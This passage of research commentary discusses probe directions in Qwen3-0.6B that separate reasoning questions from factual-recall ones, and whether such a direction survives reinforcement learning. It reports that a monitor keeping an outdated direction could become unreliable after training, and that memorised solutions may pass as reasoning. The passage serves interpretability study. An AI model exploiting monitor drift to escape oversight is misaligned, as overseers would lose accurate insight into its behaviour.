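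*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested whether such a direction stays the same during reinforcement learning. In Qwen3-0.6B, a single direction separated 200 reasoning questions from 200 factual ones with an AUC of 1.00, but a classifier given only the words of the questions reached 0.991, even after Nabi matched the two groups for length. The direction could therefore represent little more than the difference between a mathematics problem and a trivia question. But that would not explain why changing it improved answers in Hong and colleagues' experiments.

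Nabi then compared the model with a public version trained by GRPO on school mathematics. A new probe still separated the questions perfectly, but the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was only about 0.45 (1 means the same direction). A monitor that kept using the old direction could become unreliable. Nabi did not train the public version, so reinforcement learning may not be the only difference between the two models.

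Neither study tests whether a question was in the training data. Hong and colleagues define memorisation as poor generalisation to changed questions, and Nabi deliberately uses the term "factual recall" instead. A leaked mathematics problem would probably fall on the reasoning side of the direction, because it looks like any other mathematics problem. The model's answer may also look like reasoning, since the memorised solutions could include all the working.
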